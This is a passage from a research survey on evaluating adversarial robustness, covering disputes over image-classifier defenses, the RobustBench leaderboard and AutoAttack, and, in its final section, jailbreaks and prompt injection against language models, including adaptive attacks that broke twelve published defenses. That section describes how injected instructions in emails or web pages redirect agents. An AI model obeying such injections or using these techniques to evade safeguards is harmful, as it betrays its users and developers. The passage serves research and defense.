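Fort did not accept that the defense was this weak, objecting that the attackers had used a demonstration version from a public notebook. He reported a preliminary figure of more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when he attacked a stronger version, based on all 54 layers of a larger network. The difference from 14% is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different models, and the 14% was measured on only 100 images, so the true value could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. If the defenders had named one stored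 model as the definitive version, the attackers would have known which to test.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience an attacked picture of a house that the model labelled as a road, and one of the sea that it labelled as a mountain. Most people, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the model. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, the original label is no longer clearly correct. But two images and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence. To explain the fall from 47.9% to 14% this way, the attacks would have to change what people see in about a third of all test images.

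### A bug in the defense

Carlini reduced the accuracy of Sabre, a defense published at IEEE S&P 2024, to 0% by changing one line of its evaluation code. The published results already contained clear signs of a problem. Sabre's designers claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who may change each pixel value by 0.5. Such an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can score above 10%. The designers also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). They later explained that Sabre improves accuracy by removing noise. Carlini pointed out that, in that case, an attacker who left the images alone would do better than the attack they had used.

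The faulty line made the attack use an approximate gradient where it should have used the real one. The designers answered that their released code was incomplete, and supplied a version with a new component not described in the paper. The evaluation now lacked an approximation it needed around a rounding step, and adding it broke the defense again. The designers said they had left the component out of the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental. Carlini replied that if the defense failed without the component, the paper should have described it.

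The designers then said a further change would stop the second attack. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but got no details, so he published his account. The new code arrived three weeks later, with changes to about 300 lines, and he broke it by disabling one line. His technical report on Sabre, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), quotes a reply in which the designers used the phrases "outside the scope" and "not in the context of our threat model". Nearly all of this history comes from Carlini, but anyone can check the changes to the code.

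### Which replies survived

The table gives the main figures, which are for CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255 except in the rows on CIFAR-100 and Sabre. The tailored attack on DiffPure is Lee and Kim's.

| Defense | Claim | Fixed attack | Tailored attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 57.76% (AutoAttack) | 52.2% | No gain over the plain classifier |
| Defense by Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% (RayS) | 63.7% | No gain over the plain classifier |
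| ADP | 69.71% | 59.53% (AutoAttack) | 33.7% | Two groups agree on the lower figure |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 63.60% (AutoAttack) | 46.84% | Evaluators still dispute gradients and number of tries |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Resists leading attacks | 61.8% (AutoAttack) | 11% | Attackers corrected their first result |
| The same, on CIFAR-100 | Resists leading attacks | 47.9% (AutoAttack) | 14% | Defender reports over 20% for a stronger version |
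| Sabre | Over 60% (MNIST, 0.5) | — | 0% | Two revisions, both broken |

None of these defenders replied that they had meant a smaller epsilon. The size of the change did become an issue with Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but the attackers were at fault and admitted it within days. Fort's point about human perception is a criticism of the limit itself and would apply to every model on the leaderboard.

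The disputes have mostly moved from whether the attacker knew too much to narrower questions about what the attacker may do. Everyone involved accepted that an attacker may know the defense, but Mao's defense left open who controls the rest of the batch, and DiffPure left open how often the attacker may try. The complaint about special tuning doesn't appear in the published answers. Sabre's designers still replied that an attack was out of scope.

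Defenders' most durable reply has been that the outsider tested something other than their defense. It came up in the disputes over Sabre and Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and missing settings or changed batch sizes left room for it in the test-time study. In 2017, attackers often had to rebuild a defense because nobody would give them the code. Later disputes were more often about which version of the code was the right one to test. That is an improvement because an outsider can run both versions, but it doesn't help if the defenders keep producing new ones.

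Most of the progress seems to have come from stating the threat model and releasing code, and less from fixed attacks. RayS exposed the weakness of the defense by Alfarra and colleagues, but AutoAttack gave the other defenses in the table scores about 6 to 51 points higher than tailored attacks did. Croce and Hein had never claimed that AutoAttack could reliably test such designs without adjustments, and RobustBench's rules would keep most of the designs that caused these disputes off its leaderboard.

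### What acknowledgments can show

A defender's acknowledgment that an attack worked is some of the best evidence that a dispute is over, because defenders have every reason to resist giving it. In the 2020 study of adaptive attacks, 12 of the 13 groups of defenders acknowledged that the attacks on their defenses worked. AI-Guardian's designers did the same in 2023.

But nobody has published the rate at which defenders conceded before the conventions. Many may have conceded then too, since few people disputed the main message of even the 2018 attacks that broke defenses. The 2020 study also can't show whether the RobustBench leaderboard helped settle disputes, because it predates the leaderboard and the defenses it covered predate AutoAttack. Its 12 acknowledgments are, at most, evidence that stating the threat model and sharing code helped.

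Other explanations are possible. The attackers included some of the best-known people in the field, and a defender may find it easier to concede to them than to an unknown student. A defender who acknowledges that an attack works can also still say that a better version of the idea would survive.

### AutoAttack's error on admitted models

Leaderboard scores could still mislead readers if AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples on the models RobustBench admits. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found lower scores than the best known ones for 29 of 45 leading defenses, but that count doesn't show how large the differences were.

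Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured them. They started with a pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to an image. A program built a set of attacks from this pool, choosing at each step the addition that improved the results most relative to the extra computation. The program used 17 models to choose the set, and the researchers tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The models came from RobustBench and from their designers' own releases. The table compares the largest set, which is allowed 12,000 passes through the model per image, with AutoAttack at the usual limits.

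| Norm | Mean difference in robust accuracy | Models on which the new set did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | AutoAttack's score lower by 0.2 points | 5 of 13 |
| l2 | AutoAttack's score higher by 1.5 points | 13 of 13 |
| l1 | AutoAttack's score higher by 0.6 points | 10 of 13 |

AutoAttack was slightly stronger for l-infinity, the most common setting on the leaderboard, although it averaged no more than about 6,700 passes per image on any of the 13 models. A difference of 0.2 points is only two images in a thousand.

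The l2 result is weaker evidence against the leaderboard than against AutoAttack. Three ImageNet models, on which AutoAttack's scores were 3.9 to 4.8 points too high, account for almost two thirds of the total difference. All three were trained to resist l-infinity changes, and RobustBench had no l2 leaderboard for ImageNet in 2021. On the four CIFAR-10 models in the study that were trained specifically against l2 changes, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points. These four were also among the models the program had used to choose its attacks, which should have favoured the new set.

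Scionis and colleagues also compared the attacks over a range of perturbation sizes, using an index from AttackBench, an earlier benchmark of attacks. For each image, the index takes the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found. An attack scores 100% if it matches the pool's combined result at every size. Under the l-infinity norm, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 models, and the new set scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. AutoAttack doesn't search for the smallest change, so the researchers ran it at ten sizes and estimated its results in between.

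These gaps are much smaller than the 17 points for DiffPure or the 51 for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The leaderboard's scores for ordinary adversarially trained models are probably close to what current automatic attacks can achieve. They may still be too high, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues themselves warn that a model that masks its gradients could weaken all of these attacks. On k-winners-take-all, which RobustBench did admit, a further attack brought the score 11.1 points below AutoAttack's.

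### A comparison that would settle it

Someone would need to compare disputes from before and after the conventions to find out whether breaks became harder to argue away because of them. A researcher could collect about 50 published breaks from 2016 to 2018 and 50 from 2021 onwards, and record whether each defense had stated its full threat model, released a definitive version of its code and been tested against the standard attacks. Readers who did not know the dates would record which of the five replies the defenders gave, and whether they conceded or corrected their figures within a year. With 50 cases in each group, a rise in concessions from 50% to 70% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

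A rise in concessions alone would not show that the conventions worked, because researchers may simply have become used to seeing defenses fail. The rise could be credited to the conventions if concessions were clearly more common among defenses that followed them than among defenses from the same years that did not. The deciding test of the leaderboard's scores would be to give skilled attackers, human or automated, the same budget to design an attack for each admitted model. If these attacks lowered the scores by less than a point or two, AutoAttack's figures could be accepted for models of that kind. Gaps like the one for k-winners-take-all would mean that even admitted models need tailored attacks.

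## What the benchmarks fixed in place

Even where AutoAttack's scores are nearly right, they measure resistance to input changes of only one kind and size. Supporters call this a first problem whose solution should help with harder ones. Critics worry that researchers chose it for convenience and then looked no further.

Small-perturbation tests predate RobustBench. Gilmer and colleagues were already criticizing them in 2018, and Croce and colleagues adopted existing perturbation limits, such as 8/255, for the benchmark.

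The practice of ranking models at a single perturbation size comes more from the leaderboard, which needs one number to sort by. Scionis and colleagues point out that evaluation guidelines had long recommended a full curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. When they varied the size, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places in the l2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under l-infinity. Some of these moves may reflect tiny differences in accuracy at sizes where most models do poorly. Still, a model's rank depends partly on the size the field happened to settle on.

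### The top score since 2021

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presented the model that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for perturbations of up to 8/255 in April 2026. The table shows some of the strongest models of each period, with scores from RobustBench. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width.

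| Year | Network | Extra training images | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

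All of these models use some form of adversarial training. The gains since 2021 have come mostly from more data, larger networks and more computation.

Entries that share a training set show the effect of network size. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained three networks on the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest scored 58.50%, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%. The effect of data is clearest in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper in which Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. It scored 56.85% under PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.77% when nine tenths of the images were synthetic.

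MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in the values inside a trained network. With it, the model by Bartoldson and colleagues scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent record. An attack that replaced the add-on with a smooth approximation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly less than the model scores without MeanSparse. A 2023 model rose from 71.07% to 72.08% with the add-on, then fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, a third model rose from 42.67% to 44.78%, then fell to 42.25%.

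Readers can miss these corrections. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still names the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

### A predicted limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and computation could raise the score. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on synthetic data sets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the results to a formula:

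loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but E does not. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The formula led to better training choices. It implied that earlier record holders had used too large a network for the amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training compute as the 70.69% model, which has 267 million.

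The long-term prediction was that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. Training the 73.71% model took more than 10^21 operations.

This extrapolates from experiments on one family of networks to up to a billion times as much computation. A different architecture or training method could follow another curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms.

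Wu and colleagues have since reached 74.97% with a transformer, 1.26 points above the official record, though RobustBench did not list the result in April 2026. A smaller version of the network scored 71.31%. Enlarging it raised the score to 72.17%, and training the smaller version three times as long raised it to 72.52%. The 74.97% came from the large version after five times the original number of passes through the data. That score is still some 15 points below the predicted limit, so it can't show whether the limit is real.

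### What people see in the attacked images

A limit below 100% might mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their best model. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of these images correctly. Assuming they would also have been right on the other 7,371, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit the formula predicted. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the picture now seemed to show something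 else. In the rest, they could not clearly make out any object.

The match between the two estimates of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the same images without the attack, which means they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. Part of their shortfall therefore comes from images that were already hard to label. The panel was also very small, with only three team members, and the attacks targeted the model rather than the people.

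Fort had defended Ensemble Everything Everywhere partly by arguing that attacks can change what people see. The study supports that claim, but the invalid images make up only about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, whereas his argument depended on attacks changing about a third of the images in CIFAR-100 in this way. Most of the leading model's failures are still real mistakes, since 1,902 of the 2,629 attacked images remained valid.

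Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the 727 invalid images came from attacks on one model, and attacks on another might make different images invalid. They also cite evidence that adversarial examples fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. If so, the share of invalid images could grow as models improve, and someone would have to keep checking it.

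### When robustness becomes a mistake

Supporters of the benchmarks call robustness to input changes that are small in lp norm necessary but not sufficient. Their argument that it is necessary depends on the assumption that no change within the allowed lp distance alters the correct label. If one does, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues built such cases on MNIST. In one, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but overly insensitive models still classified it as a 3. To generate examples automatically, they took a digit and searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the original towards that image as far as the limit permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50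 digits by hand in an image editor.

Forty people classified the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Largest change per pixel value | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues has a proved accuracy of at least 87% for perturbations of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same even when people saw a different digit.

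The same problem affects the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, at which the proof and AutoAttack left only 64 images unsettled. Those bounds settle how often the network keeps the original label, but not how often it classifies the altered images correctly, because some changes within 0.3 turn one digit into another.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared models on the altered images whose labels had changed. With changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these images, while an adversarially trained network agreed on none. Even a network trained against changes smaller than 0.1 was more vulnerable to this attack than the undefended one. The percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but every robust model did worse than the undefended one.

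Choosing a better radius can't fully solve the problem. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 has size 6, while a harmless change in brightness has size 10. A model robust only to changes smaller than 6 may still fail on the brightness change, but one robust to all changes up to size 10 must label the 5 as a 3.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building a perfect measure of distance, which would avoid the problem, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Such a measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another, so anyone who had it could classify a new image by copying the label of the nearest known example.

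How much this matters depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and they suspect that defenses aimed at 32/255 are too insensitive. The later human study suggests the effect is much smaller at 8/255. Raising a model's score from 50% to 70% at that radius must mostly remove real mistakes. Near 90%, further gains could mean the model is ignoring changes people can see.

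### Attacks of other kinds

If the lp-ball was a useful first problem, progress on it should help against other attacks. Early evidence was discouraging. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet models against attacks not used in training, including four new ones, and found that existing defenses gave little robustness.

Training a model against one attack may not protect it from a slightly larger attack of the same type. Tramèr and colleagues note that an MNIST model trained against changes of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

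Croce and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite several studies in which lp training improved robustness to unseen perturbations. In their own tests, CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on photographs from other sources. But nobody had chosen those images to fool the model, and the models with higher robust accuracy often had higher ordinary accuracy too. A defense can make a model more robust to a new attack and still leave it vulnerable, so these findings don't contradict those of Kang and colleagues.

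A norm also leaves out much of what a change looks like. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker may alter a few pixel values a lot or many a little. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, took attacks that usually concentrate on a few values and capped each change at 32/255 or less. Across 18 tests on ordinary models, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, so two attacks with the same ℓ1 size can look quite different and work almost equally well. Results varied more on adversarially trained models.

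### The boards that never came

In 2021, Croce and colleagues planned to add leaderboards for other threat models once the community had widely accepted them. Five years later, Bunzel found the same four adversarial leaderboards. They had grown from about 100 models to 186, but all four still used the l-infinity or l2 norm.

| Possible board named in 2021 | On RobustBench in 2026 | Tests elsewhere |
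|---|---|---|
| Sparse changes (l0 or l1) | None | Curves by Scionis and colleagues |
| Adversarial patches | None | — |
| Several norms together | None | *Auto-ART* |
| Corruptions chosen by an attacker | None | — |
| Attacks unseen in training | None | OODRobustBench |

In May 2022 Croce and colleagues did add 3D corruptions to the ImageNet board for common corruptions, but no attacker chooses those.

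Other groups have built some of the missing tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) runs l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks on ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 board and reports that this exposes failures that tests with a single norm miss. OODRobustBench, a separate leaderboard, tests models against six kinds of attack they were not trained for. These include changes of colour, small shifts of pixels, and two attacks that limit the change by a learned measure of visual similarity. For models trained at 8/255, the attacks also include l-infinity changes of 12/255.

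The maintainers may have added no new boards because they had little time, or because they required a threat model to be widely accepted first. But a threat model without a board is less likely to become widely accepted, since researchers have no ready list of scores to compare with. This is the most plausible way the leaderboard helped keep the problem narrow, even though it didn't define the problem.

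### Other ways to limit the attacker

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) argues that perfect accuracy in an lp-ball may be neither achievable nor desirable. In one example, noise, blur and stronger colours can each change some pixel value in a photograph of a rose hip by 240/255 and still leave a rose hip, while another change of the same l-infinity size turns it into something else.

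Their alternative, projected displacement, takes the direction of a change into account. A direction is unsafe if moving the image far enough along it would change the correct label. For a change δ to an image x, the threat is

largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u)

The product δ · u is the distance that δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is the distance at which the label changes. If the label changes at a distance of 10, a δ that moves the image 5 in that direction has a threat of 0.5. A much larger δ at right angles to every unsafe direction has a threat of 0.

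Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from training images with other labels. Existing attacks still work with the new limit, and the team ran an adapted AutoAttack on leading models from RobustBench. Attackers can fool similarity measures that rely on neural networks, a weakness that projected displacement avoids. But the estimate of unsafe directions depends on which training images are available, so it could miss one that a person would recognise.

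Scionis and colleagues keep the norms but drop the fixed epsilon. At each perturbation size, they take the highest robust accuracy that any model achieves, then rank models by how far their accuracy falls below that line over the whole range. This prevents a model from leading the ranking because of one favourable size. However, adding a new model can raise the line against which all the others are measured, and a wide enough range includes perturbations large enough to change the correct label.

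### Why researchers still use the ball

Despite the criticism, lp-balls remain the default. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs its attacks at 8/255 unless otherwise specified. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses the same limits as RobustBench on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) also uses norm-bounded attacks, but it reports MNIST results at 0.20, a size for which RobustBench has no leaderboard, so the use of norms extends beyond the leaderboard's influence.

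Some researchers report AutoAttack results even when the test doesn't suit their purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, mostly compared models that had no defense. AutoAttack reduced nearly all of these models to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare, so the study used milder attacks as its main test. It still included AutoAttack results because the benchmark is so important in the field.

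There are good reasons for the habit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that no norm models human perception perfectly, but that norms make the threat model mathematically explicit. Shirian and colleagues cite doubts about norms as a model of security, but also say that norms make comparisons reproducible. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to almost 75% under the same limit. If the limit had changed every year, nobody could tell how much of the rise was progress.

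The models have also become more practical. Bunzel notes that papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. On unaltered images, the average robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for 8/255 is 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and on CIFAR-100 the gap is 17.5 points. The gap is smaller for the best models. The best robust network of 2020 was more accurate overall than an undefended network with 95% accuracy on unaltered images only if attackers sent more than about 8% of all images. For the 2024 record holder, that threshold is below 2%, though it is still about 7% against the best ordinary models, which reach 99.5%.

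Training against small changes has uses beyond security. Khan and colleagues argue that if invisible changes can fool a model, it is also hard to interpret. Croce and colleagues list benefits for transfer learning, where developers adapt a trained model to a new task, and for training image generators. They also found that robust accuracy tends to vary less from class to class in models where it is higher overall.

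But they also found that most models trained for l-infinity robustness were underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model, although a simple correction removed much of the difference. These models were also worse at recognising images unlike anything in their training data. The benefits justify studying small perturbations, but they don't show that a higher score makes a model safer against an attacker who can use other methods.

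### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most direct test would be to run several other kinds of attack, with equal effort, on all the models available in RobustBench. Researchers would first have to confirm that the altered images still fit their original labels. If models with higher lp scores also did better on these attacks, after allowing for ordinary accuracy, network size and training data, the lp ball would have been a useful first problem. If the advantage disappeared, the scores would mostly measure progress on the benchmark itself.

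A training experiment could show how much the default focus on lp attacks has held back robustness. Researchers would train pairs of identical networks with the same data and computation, one against lp attacks and the other against a mixture of attacks or a limit such as projected displacement. They would then test both on attacks that were not used to train either one. If the second group clearly did better, it would mean that the field had focused on the wrong target.

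Researchers could estimate RobustBench's effect by comparing the share of defense papers that tested only against lp attacks before and after the leaderboard launched in 2020. If that share rose among papers on image classifiers, without a similar rise in fields that have no such leaderboard, it would suggest that RobustBench narrowed the research. If the share was just as high before 2020, the leaderboard only reflected a choice that researchers had already made.

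## Whether the conventions carry over to language models

Research on adversarial attacks has largely moved from image classifiers to language models, where the lp-ball has no obvious counterpart. Two kinds of attack get most of the attention. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that makes a model produce content its developer wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Injections are most dangerous when the model is acting as an agent, because agents can send messages or move money.

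Researchers usually report the attack success rate, so low numbers are good for the defender. A better attacker may succeed more often, so a measured rate is only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

| | Image classifier | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker's input | No colour value moves by more than 8/255 | Usually none | Where the attacker can write, but rarely what |
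| Success for the attacker | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer | An action the user did not ask for |
| Who decides | Anyone who compares the label with the known one | Usually another language model | Often a program |

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacking and defending language models is not making progress. Their co-authors Carlini and Tramèr had spent years breaking image defenses. They think the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones.

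Attacks are harder to define for language models, partly because a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. With image classifiers, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so the altered image has to remain recognisable as a cat. Researchers approximated this rule by requiring the image to stay within an lp-ball around the original. The developer of a language model wants it never to produce certain content, whatever the prompt, so any text may count as an attack. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. That would be pointless when testing an image classifier, because the attacker could simply train it to be wrong.

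Without a limit, researchers can disagree about which successes matter. For example, a model that repeats a harmful passage supplied by the attacker has produced harmful text but revealed no new weakness. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that even people struggle to judge harmfulness without expertise, for instance when deciding whether instructions for a bomb would work.

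Finding the worst-case input is harder for text than for images because text comes in separate units. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can't change a word slightly. Harm also has no natural loss function, so attackers often use a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. The best jailbreaks have tended to come from people, so defenders can't rely on a program to find the worst case. Without a bounded set of inputs, they also have little hope of proving anything about it.

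In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that a white-box gradient attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded only 24.1% of the time. A black-box attack in which one language model writes injections for another succeeded 45.2% of the time. On an image classifier, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking. Hofer and colleagues instead attribute this gap to the instability of the gradient attack under a reasonable computing budget, so the same result is much weaker evidence of gradient masking in a language model.

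Another check from the 2019 guidelines doesn't carry over to language models. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always fool the classifier, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that automated attacks on language models have no such limit and still often fail, even on undefended models.

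Evaluation is harder mainly because of the judge. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool a judge as they can any other model. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Evaluators also have to check that the defended model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything never produces anything harmful. This is hard to check because no single test set covers everything people do with a language model.

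Companies also update their models without announcing it. If one researcher breaks a model in March and another fails to repeat the attack in May, the model may have become more robust, or the company may have added a filter for that one attack. Defenders of image models could release a stored model to rule out the complaint that an outsider had tested something else, but only the company can do that for these language models.

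### The case for simpler problems

Rando and colleagues also present opposing views, the best of which is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally chosen the real ones. Small perturbations were always a stand-in for real attacks, and researchers could easily define a similar one for language, such as jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length. Most have preferred to study attackers without artificial limits, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018.

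Rando and colleagues accept part of this. They think showing that a real system fails is worthwhile, even when nobody can measure the harm exactly. But they want research aimed at scientific understanding to use narrow, formal problems, and each paper to state which of the two purposes it serves.

Others argue that jailbreaks are the easier problem, because a classifier must answer "guacamole" for some images and not for others, whereas a language model must never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take so many forms that this rule is hard to define or test. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see this as progress in the average case, with little improvement in the worst case.

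Schwinn and colleagues propose narrow problems of the kind that Rando and colleagues want. One is to test only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which are far easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. Success is unambiguous because the model either reveals the key or doesn't. Researchers also know beforehand that a successful input exists, so if an attack fails, they know it was too weak, whereas a failed attack on an image classifier may mean that the classifier is robust.

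Schwinn and colleagues want public leaderboards, standard attack code and open models to compare defenses. They also ask companies to give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period, which would deal with the problem of silent updates.

Their own counterarguments include the danger that simple tasks drift away from real threats. A real attacker faces input filters, output filters and monitoring as well as a model. People have also jailbroken most leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed. The hidden key therefore seems better suited to testing attacks than to testing products. If an attack can't recover a key known to be recoverable, its failure against another system is poor evidence that the system is safe. But a model that keeps its key may still fail in ordinary use.

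### What the benchmarks fix

HarmBench is a widely used jailbreak benchmark in which a model classifies answers as harmful or not. Researchers can use their own attacks. Schwinn and colleagues object that it treats copyright violations as security failures, although some developers never told their models not to reproduce existing text. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's requests concern copyright, and a model grants all of them by design but resists every attack on the rest. Its attack success rate would be 20%, entirely because its developer's policy on copyright differs from the benchmark's.

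JailbreakBench, another benchmark from 2024, was built in part by five of the eight people who built the image benchmark RobustBench. However, no jailbreak benchmark can limit the attacker's text as neatly as epsilon limits a perturbation to an image.

Prompt injection is easier to score. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 realistic tasks for an agent and 629 security tests. Each test combines a user's request with an attacker's goal and marks where the attacker's text will appear, such as the body of an email. After the agent has finished, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the forbidden message was sent or the money was transferred, so no judge has to interpret the agent's words. Rando and colleagues agree that such goals are often clear and that success can be measured directly. They still object that the environments are simulated, that new tasks take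 a lot of work to build, and that the attacker may write anything.

AgentDojo leaves limits on the length and format of injections to future work. A complete threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows. Hofer and colleagues separate access to the model's parameters from knowledge of the user's exact task, since an attacker may have either without the other. The threat model should also specify how many times the attacker may try.

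AgentDojo's designers called the attacks supplied with it relatively simple, but many defenders reported their success rates against those fixed strings as a measure of robustness. AutoAttack is also a fixed program, but it searches for a new perturbation for each model and image. A list of prewritten strings involves no search, so it is closer to the old examples that DEEPSEC replayed on defended models. A newer platform, *PIArena* (2026), lets researchers plug attacks, defenses and benchmarks into one framework, which makes it easier to run the same attacks on every defense.

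### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, and its members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

They repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them and improved the best ones. They did this using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, and an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defense, they chose the attack they considered most likely to work.

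| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimizes a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Above 90% each |
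| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret signal | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a hidden request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Using AgentDojo's own attack strings, Nasr and colleagues had measured success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

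Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, so defenders can't easily attribute the results to a judge's scoring errors. The success rates don't rank the defenses, because each defense was tested with the procedure from its original paper. Secrecy gave MELON little protection. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it, as evaluators should assume under Kerckhoffs' principle.

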